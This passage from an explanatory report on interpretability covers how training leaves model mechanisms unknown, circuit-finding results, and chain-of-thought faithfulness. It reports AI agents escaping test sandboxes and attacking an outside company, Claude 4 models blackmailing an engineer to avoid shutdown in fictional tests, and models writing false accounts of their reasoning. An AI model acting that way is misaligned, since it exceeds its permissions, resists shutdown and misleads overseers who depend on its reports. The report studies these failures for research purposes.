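# The gap between what developers believe a language model computes and what it actually computes

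## What developers can see in a language model and what they have to infer

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel calculations, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had carried the 1, as taught in school.

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. The developers choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour they reward, and they can record every number the model computes. None of this gives them a description of the model's mechanism, which is the procedure it uses to turn an input into an output. Anthropic states in *Tracing the thoughts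 of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do.

### How a model comes to be

A language model starts as a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still like because it is small enough to study in detail, has 124 million weights. Large models have billions or trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that nobody knows how to pick good values in advance, so developers begin with random ones. The model then predicts what comes next in a snippet of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, a process that repeats trillions of times.

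The quantity that the algorithm lowers is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right continuation costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The formula has no term for how the model arrived at *p*. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, conclude that developers have no grounds to expect a model's internals to divide into meaningful units, or its stated reasons to match its computation, because training never asked for either. (Their company, Guide Labs, builds models with such requirements trained in, so they have a stake in the argument.)

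Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a model that can predict text it hasn't seen must have learned regularities from its training text, and that someone could in principle find this structure. Both views can be right, because training may force a model to develop structure, but not necessarily in a form people recognise.

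In a later stage, developers train the model on its own answers. The model writes a reply, and a person, an automatic check or a second model scores it. The automatic check might test whether a program runs, and the second model, called a reward model, has learned to imitate people's ratings. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score again applies to what the model wrote, and nobody in either stage writes down the steps the model should follow. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard University, told Quanta that the work resembles growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

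### One sentence through the network

Suppose GPT-2 Small receives the words "The capital of France is". It first splits them into five tokens, the words or word fragments it takes as input and produces as output. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers that it learned in training and adds a second list that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

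The five vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. At "is", for example, it can add information from the vector at "France". A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately and adds its own result. A token's vector enters the layer as *r* and leaves as *r* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the output of attention and *m* is what the feed-forward network computes from *r* + *a*. The explainer *Rune article companion* describes the running vector as scratch paper, which in an arithmetic problem might hold a note that a given token is the first number of the sum.

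After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token, *h*, to score each of the 50,257 tokens it can write. Each candidate token *y* has a learned vector, *W*<sub>*y*</sub>. The model multiplies *h* and *W*<sub>*y*</sub> number by number and adds up the products to get the token's score, *h* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

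An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. For this five-token sentence, the residual stream alone contains 5 × 768 × 13 = 49,920 numbers, counting the starting vectors and the output of each layer. A developer with access to the weights can save all of these numbers, or change any of them partway through a run and let the run continue. Such a change is called an intervention, and much of what people know about models' mechanisms comes from interventions.

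### Why a complete record is not an explanation

Researchers studying a language model can measure it exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, unlike biologists and physicists, who work with imperfect instruments. What, then, do these researchers still have to infer?

In the first paper of the series *The Strange Science of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the most complete explanation possible of a network's output. If a network *f* gives the output *y* for an input *x*, this explanation lists every operation the network performed to get from *x* to *y*. They call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It is formally a proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*, with no gaps or errors, and it exists for every output of every model.

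The trace of a forward pass also doesn't give developers an understanding of the model. For the sentence about France, it contains several hundred million multiplications. Someone could check each one and still not know what the model would do with Italy, or with the same question in German. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, people understand something when they have a description that is much shorter than the observations and lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. For a pendulum, one equation and a starting position replace an endless table of its position at each moment. The trace is like that table because it records each step without providing a shorter description.

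The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a computation is for, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical process that carries out the algorithm. When a language model adds two numbers, the purpose is to get the sum. Carrying the 1 is one algorithm for this, and combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is another. Developers know practically everything about the physical level, which includes the model's multiplications, but they are uncertain about the algorithm.

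### Three gaps

The complaint that nobody understands these models runs together three shortfalls, which come apart in practice.

The behaviour gap is the difference between what developers meant a model to do and what it does. In 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) inside sealed environments. Some agents got out, obtained credentials and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that was not part of the task. Developers can see this kind of gap in logs, though sometimes they find it late.

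The mechanism gap is the difference between the procedure developers believe a model follows and the one it actually follows. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in its reasoning that the attack might be unauthorised, and then continued. The essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* distinguishes a description of the agent's behaviour, that it acted as though finishing the task outweighed its other constraints, from a claim about mechanism, that the model represented the conflict internally and resolved it in favour of the task. The claim about mechanism needs evidence that the logs do not contain. The essay points out that if the agent had stopped, observers could have said just as easily that it understood the boundary and respected it.

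The self-report gap is the difference between a model's account of its own processing and the computation it actually performs. For example, a model's explanation of an addition may include carrying the 1 even though the model computed the sum another way. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, can be wrong in the same way.

The subject here is the mechanism gap, and the other gaps matter for their effect on it. Unwanted behaviour is often the first sign that developers misunderstood a mechanism, although good behaviour does not show that they understood it. Self-reports are the easiest evidence about mechanism to obtain, but anybody who takes them at face value adopts their errors. One gap can exist without the others. When Claude answered an addition problem with 95, the answer was correct and was what its developers wanted, and the researchers who had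 traced the computation knew at least in outline how Claude produced it, but Claude's own account of its method was false.

### Two senses of "latent space"

People often describe a model's internal processing as happening in "latent space". In the technical sense, latent space is the vector space in which activations live. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a property of the text may correspond to a direction or a region there. The essay *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) uses the phrase this way when it argues that people should think of today's AI more in terms of representation and processing in latent space, and less in terms of predicting tokens. A developer with access to the model can see everything in this space, which is hidden only from people who read just the output.

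The looser use comes from statistics, where a latent variable is an unobserved cause that a researcher assumes to explain patterns in data. In this use, "latent space" means the range of hidden processes that are compatible with what anyone has observed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact term for nearly the same idea, "equivalence class", which is the set of hypotheses that a given set of interactions with the model cannot tell apart. Its example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who looks at them, weighs them and picks them up will find no difference until they use a magnet.

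A developer can know the value of every coordinate in the vector space and still have many different processes the model could be using. Narrowing them down takes the right experiment, and recording more data from the same runs may not help at all.

### A working measure of the gap

The field has no agreed unit for the mechanism gap. The working measure that follows is this report's own, assembled from parts that others have defined. It needs an explanation *E*, a set of inputs *X*, a set of interventions *I*, and one number that stands for the output, such as the logit of a particular token. For each input and intervention, someone works out from *E* alone how far that number should move, then makes the intervention and sees how far it does move. The gap is the average size of the error:

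gap(*E*; *X*, *I*) = average, over *x* in *X* and *i* in *I*, of | predicted change − observed change |

Suppose that, according to the explanation, GPT-2 Small gets the name of the capital from the activation at "France". A researcher replaces that activation with the one at "Italy" in an otherwise identical sentence. If the predicted fall in the logit of "Paris" is 5 and the actual fall is 2, the error for this trial is 3.

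The comparison of predicted with observed change comes from Madsen and colleagues, who call an explanation faithful when the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance across a stated family of interventions. They also require the interventions to put the network into states that training has prepared it for, because otherwise the experiment measures how the network reacts to nonsense.

Earlier work on when a simple causal model fairly summarises a detailed one also used averaging. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the distance between the two models both in the worst case and as an expected value over interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, 2023) generalises this method. The researcher chooses a distance measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a summary statistic such as the mean, and all three choices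 affect the result.

The paper's toy example shows how much a simple model's answers can differ from those of the detailed model it represents. The detailed model adds two whole numbers. The simple one handles only multiples of ten, so it rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 14 + 23 it gives 30, which matches the true sum of 37 rounded down the same way. For 17 + 25 it gives 30 instead of 40, because it misses the carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, and each missed carry causes an error of 10, so the average error is 4.5.

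If the test set contains only numbers that end in 0 to 4, no carry occurs and the same simple model scores a perfect 0. With only numbers that end in 5 to 9, the same model scores 10, which is also its worst case on the full set.

In real models too, the circuit that researchers find can depend on the prompts they use to find it. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) scored each circuit by how much of the full model's performance remained when they disabled everything outside it, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit they found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They also compared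 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

A good average score can also hide two separate mechanisms. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the team's circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. But a single circuit drawn from an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Someone who saw only those last two scores might conclude that the model uses one procedure for both.

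Testing an explanation on new inputs can show that it is wrong. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a model of 599,296 weights trained to add three-digit numbers. Some of its components seemed to be doing the arithmetic on the examples used to find them, but failed on new ones.

Scores can vary widely even on a single input, for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit whose error rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew, although more connections should have reduced the error. The suspected cause is that the usual score divides by a quantity that is close to zero for some inputs. The working measure above avoids this by leaving the difference undivided, but its values therefore depend on the scale of the output, so a gap of 3 may not be equally bad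 in two different models.

The measure also gives a perfect score of 0, on any set, to a complete copy of the network offered as an explanation of itself, because the copy predicts every effect of every intervention. The score is meaningful only for explanations short enough for a person to use, and these will nearly always leave some error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that how much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept an error that would be too large if the same explanation had to guarantee how the model will behave.

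## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism

Most of what developers know about a model comes from giving it inputs and checking its outputs. Training scores only outputs, so two internal processes that always produce the same outputs receive the same reward. A test that checks only answers cannot distinguish them, however many questions it contains.

After such a test, developers are still uncertain how the model would handle untried inputs and what procedure produced the answers they saw. More tests of the same kind reduce the uncertainty about untried inputs, but may reveal nothing about the procedure.

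### Counting the functions that still fit

Suppose a program reads ten bits and answers yes or no. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible inputs, and a function assigns one answer to each, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible functions. The program is supposed to answer yes when the number of ones is even, and it passes tests on 900 different inputs. The other 124 answers are unknown, so 2<sup>124</sup> functions, or about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>, fit the results. For any untested input, exactly half of these functions give yes. If all functions were equally likely to begin with, the tester would learn nothing about the next answer from the 900 correct ones.

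Testing all 1,024 inputs would show which function the program computes, but several mechanisms could compute it. The program might count the ones and check whether the total is even, start from yes and switch its answer at every 1, or look the answer up in a stored table. Nobody can test every input to a language model. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible inputs that are just five tokens long.

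The usual reply is that training produces some of the surviving functions far more readily than others. Suppose training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the even-ones rule and otherwise picks a function completely at random. A random function passes all 900 tests with a probability of 2<sup>−900</sup>, or about 10<sup>−271</sup>. A program that has passed them is therefore about 10<sup>265</sup> times more likely to follow the rule than to be a random function that passed by chance.

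This works only against rivals that were improbable from the start. If two functions *f* and *g* both pass every test, Bayes' rule gives

P(*f* | tests) / P(*g* | tests) = P(*f*) / P(*g*).

The tests do not change the odds between *f* and *g* that training set. If training is as likely to produce a rival as the intended rule, the two will still be equally likely after 900 tests, or after 900 million. Anyone who relies on the reply therefore needs evidence about which functions training is more likely to produce.

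*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small networks. The main task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, here one with 31 hours. The team withheld 40% of the 961 possible pairs of numbers from training. More than 10<sup>572</sup> functions agree with the training pairs and differ on the withheld ones. Even so, networks trained by a standard method got 99.8% of the withheld pairs right on average. With some other ways of computing the weight adjustments, networks also learned every training pair, but only by memorising them. Training can evidently favour the intended function very strongly, but this depends on choices that developers make.

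The networks that generalised all used the same basic algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons, the individual units in a layer. Networks trained with the standard method used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to 254. Accuracy on the withheld pairs fell only slightly, to 97.6%, so the scores alone would hardly reveal the difference. But the spread-out networks were more robust to random deletion of neurons, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

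Text used early in a language model's training can change which functions the model later tends to learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the fine-tuning examples alone, since both models had the same ones.

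### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition also provided the best-known example of two mechanisms producing the same correct answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. Some networks had ordinary attention, while others had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Networks of both types reached 100% accuracy, but they seemed to use different algorithms, which the team named the clock and the pizza.

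Both algorithms begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, measured clockwise from 12. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1, so its answer to 10 + 3 is 1.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, measured straight across the dial. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies on the line through the centre from 15° to 195°. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 12 and 1 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 on the dial. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

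In the networks, the number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The clock algorithm gets the summed angle by multiplying coordinates, using the identity

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

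cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses absolute values to turn the line into an answer. Its score is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The correct sum still scores highest, but the extra factor shrinks as *a* and *b* move towards opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and with six it returned to 100%.

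The team also used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the score of the correct answer varied among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided this by the score's variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the example network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

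Another measure compared how the scores respond to a small change in the first number's vector with how they respond to a small change in the second's. These responses should match in a pizza network, which only uses the average of the two vectors, but generally not in a clock network. The similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the other. Clocks and pizzas were not the only solutions, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged their numbers in circles.

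The measure based on *a* − *b* needs only the output scores, not access to the network's internals. This supports an argument by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They accept that many algorithms can fit one task but object to treating behaviour as irrelevant to mechanism. Experiments that look for edge cases, failure patterns and other signatures of a particular algorithm can rule out some hypotheses, even though a simple accuracy score cannot.

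Later work has made the example less clear-cut. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number below 91. Only 10, for example, leaves remainders of 3 and 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct sum is the candidate that all the groups share.

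In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and re-examined models that Zhong's team had released. In the supposed clock model, the first layer after attention had the same disc-shaped arrangement as in the pizza model. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their appendix complicates this a little, because networks with ordinary and fixed attention still differ strongly on the 2023 measure of how scores respond to each input.

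Researchers could inspect every weight of a tiny network and run it on all 3,481 possible inputs, yet they were still revising their account of its algorithm more than two years later. They disagree partly about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms.

### Arvan's argument that no evidence is enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes much further. In January 2025 he argued in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that researchers can never reliably find out which function a language model has learned. A model can be used in an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny part of them. For any well-behaved function that fits their observations, endless others fit equally well but go wrong later.

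His example compares a model that tells people the truth with one that does so until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. The two models behave identically before that moment. The date has passed without an AI taking power, but the argument works equally well with any later date.

Much of this is an old problem about induction. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" so that, roughly, something is grue if people observe it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Goodman asked what justifies preferring "green". Few people conclude from this that we can't know anything about emeralds. If the mere existence of rival functions made knowledge impossible, we couldn't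 know anything about bridges, medicines or other people either.

The argument that finite evidence cannot rule out a later change in behaviour would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. He proposes keeping AI in line as societies do with people, using police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next January.

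Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because there are so many more misaligned functions. But the number of functions does not determine their probabilities, which depend on how readily training produces each one. In the ten-bit example, the functions that broke the rule outnumbered the correct one by about 10<sup>37</sup> to 1, yet the correct one could still be overwhelmingly likely.

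Even so, people have more reason to suspect that a language model's behaviour will change than that an emerald's colour will. Training can reward a model that behaves well only when someone is checking, and some models can recognise a test. Arvan also points out that no one has tested a model that really holds power over people. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from simulations, which are weaker evidence than repeated observation of the same situation.

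Arvan says that his argument also covers research on the insides of models, because such research also samples only a few of the situations a model could face. This seems wrong as a claim about what is possible in principle. Once training ends, a model's weights determine the probabilities it will compute for every input, including inputs about events that haven't happened yet. A model that starts lying on a certain date needs something in its weights or its input to make the date matter. Someone who had the ten-bit program's code could work out the other 124 answers without running any tests.

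His case is stronger as a description of current practice. Researchers usually record activations on a selection of prompts and generalise from those. This can go wrong, as it did with the circuit that worked on questions about the first box but failed on the eighth. In one research programme, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid this dependence on samples. Its researchers cannot assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples, and must instead derive such facts from the weights.

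Critics of sweeping arguments against interpretability often grant much of what Arvan says. The essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a model's weights have room for arbitrarily deceptive behaviour, and that distinguishing such behaviour from harmless randomness is probably mathematically impossible. But a result about the worst possible network is little evidence about the networks that training usually produces. Another essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability methods are unlikely to be a highly reliable safeguard, which is a weaker claim than saying they provide no evidence.

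Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares Arvan's starting point. He writes that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding models' internal mechanisms, and so struggle to rule it out. He concludes that developers need to see inside the models much more clearly. This seems the more reasonable response, since Arvan shows that good behaviour can't prove a model safe, but not that all further evidence is worthless.

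### When training on the test cases did not carry over

Developers met this problem in practice when they tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes threatened an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't carry over well to agents.

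Researchers tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on examples of good behaviour. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. After training the model on these transcripts, they measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Every training example showed the right decision in a situation much like the tests, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

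The team got better results when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the decision. They generated these responses with added instructions about values, which they removed before training. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
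| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right decision | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. In that audit, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. It had been trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

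A model that has learned to refuse in familiar types of scenario and a model that has learned a broader principle can both pass the original tests. The audit examined only behaviour, but it gave the team some evidence about which model they had because it covered situations unlike the training data. Training on cases like the test had made the test less useful, since a low score was now weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

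The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Other kinds of training carried over too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

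Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on expectations about AI learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. But they are again inferring the mechanism from behaviour, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism behind several of their results, including why documents about the constitution worked better than the same material presented as conversations.

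## What a model's own account reveals about its reasoning

Correct answers don't show how a model reached them, so an obvious next step is to read what the model writes about its reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and almost any model will explain an answer when asked. Reading either requires no access to the weights.

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, because every token a model writes becomes input for the next one, but an explanation written after the answer comes too late to affect it. Claude, for example, had already answered 95 when it wrote that it had carried the 1. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be part of how the model reached its answer, although a model may also ignore what it has written or use information it has not written down.

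A model's explanation can sound sensible without reflecting what the model computed. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility, or how coherent and understandable people find an explanation, from faithfulness, or how closely it reflects the computation. A model that has learned from many textbook solutions can write a plausible explanation whether or not it used the textbook method to get its answer.

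### Four conditions for a faithful account

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it identifies every causally important factor behind the answer and correctly describes how they relate. The paper breaks this down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. One school problem can illustrate all four. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

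Causal relevance requires each step of the written reasoning to affect the answer. If someone changes the 13 to 16, lets the model continue, and it still answers 30, that step had no effect.

Causal dependence means that the written reasoning determines the answer. If the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may write the same steps it would write without the hint, but copy 32 into the last one and never mention the hint. The text still looks like a derivation, but the hint determined the answer.

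A complete account of a model's reasoning includes every factor that was critical to its answer. Suppose a model is asked for the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. This is a standard textbook example, so the model could recall the answer, 13, from memory while writing out the calculation with squares and roots. Its account would then be incomplete because it leaves out where the number came from.

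A model's account is sound only if its steps meet the usual standards of correct reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle and knows that two sides are 5 and 12. If it writes that the third side is 16 and then gives a perimeter of 30, its account is unsound, because 5 + 12 + 16 = 33.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the definition. A model that makes an arithmetic slip and reports it accurately has described the true causes of its answer, but its account is unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not strictly required, but they also list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. Relevance, dependence and completeness matter more for finding out what mechanism produced an answer. A simplified causal model of the computation is complete enough if it includes the parts that mattered, even if it doesn't record every multiplication.

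Researchers can test whether a written reasoning step affects a model's answer by editing the text. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about √144, and the model still answered 12. The step may still have contributed to the original answer, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. An edit that does change the answer is also ambiguous, since the model may only be reacting to text it would never write.

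### Planting a hint

Another test changes the prompt instead of the chain of thought. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that the answer is C. If the model answers A the first time and C the second, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The researcher repeats this for many questions and reports how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

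In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue by reordering the options in a prompt's sample questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led a model to a wrong answer, the model wrote detailed reasons for that answer.

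Both models are old and were not trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models that were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. The training seems to help a lot, but R1's two scores are 20 points apart, so the rate must also depend on how researchers design the test.

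Sometimes a model invents a derivation to fit a hint. The Anthropic team that traced Claude's addition also gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out several steps, including a cosine value of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The trace of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and produced the 0.8 because that value would lead to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might settle a close decision between two options that the model did compare in the way it described. The model's chain of thought would then be incomplete but mostly true.

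Random answer changes can also lower the measured rate at which a model mentions a hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions twice without a hint and changes its answer 9% of the time, evenly across the other three options. About 30 of those 90 changes will land on whichever wrong option a researcher has picked for the hint. If 150 answers switch to that option when the hint is added, and the model mentions the hint in 36 of them, the raw rate is 24%. But about 30 of those switches would have happened without the hint, so the hint caused only about 120, and the rate among those is 30%.

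Corrections like this still leave a rate of 25% far below 100%. Barez and colleagues accept the warning but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They add that a high rate would prove little, because a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other causes. A low rate is good evidence that the chain of thought omits things that matter, but it doesn't measure how much of the text is false.

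### Corrected errors and hidden shortcuts

Chains of thought can also misrepresent a model's computation when nobody has planted anything. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes make an error in their written reasoning and then continue as if they hadn't. In the triangle problem, this would mean writing 16 for the third side and then using 13 in the sum. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. The right number must have come from some computation that the text doesn't show. A careful reader can catch these cases from the text alone, because it contradicts itself.

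Shortcuts are harder to detect. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, models occasionally made a nonsensical leap and still gave the correct solution. A reader who knows the mathematics can spot such a leap. But when a model writes out a coherent textbook method and gets the answer another way, as Claude did with 36 + 59, a reader can discover the difference only by examining the model's internals.

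Barez and colleagues describe accounts of this kind as "lossy, not false", and consider them useful once someone has validated them. That description seems too generous for Claude's account of how it did addition, which was false as well as incomplete. However, Claude gave this account after its answer, so it was not a chain of thought.

Such omissions may arise partly from how transformers compute. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall a memorised fact, find 24 in the 8 times table and work out the division at the same time, in different attention heads. A sentence can describe only one of these methods, and the model tends to write the one that reads best. The evidence comes mostly from small models such as Llama-2 7B. This explanation also accounts for missing causes better than invented ones, because a model could in principle list all three methods.

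### How much research depends on the chain of thought

Barez and colleagues studied how far researchers trust these texts by collecting 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on excerpts, by how much they relied on the chain of thought for interpretability. In 217 papers, a central method or safety argument treated the chain of thought as an account of what the model had computed. A typical example is a method that diagnoses a model's errors by reading its reasoning. Another 152 papers presented the chain of thought to people as an explanation but based no method or argument on it.

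The proportion was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in autonomous robots, including self-driving cars (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, a sample too small to compare with the average. The monthly figures did not decline, even as evidence of unfaithfulness accumulated.

Some conclusions in the papers that the survey counts as depending on the chain of thought may still be right. Of the 217 papers, 31 used the chain of thought to oversee a model or to justify deploying it. Some of these may not need a fully faithful account, because a monitor that looks for bad intentions can succeed even if the model writes down only part of its plan.

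### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that a model generally has to use them to solve hard problems. In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

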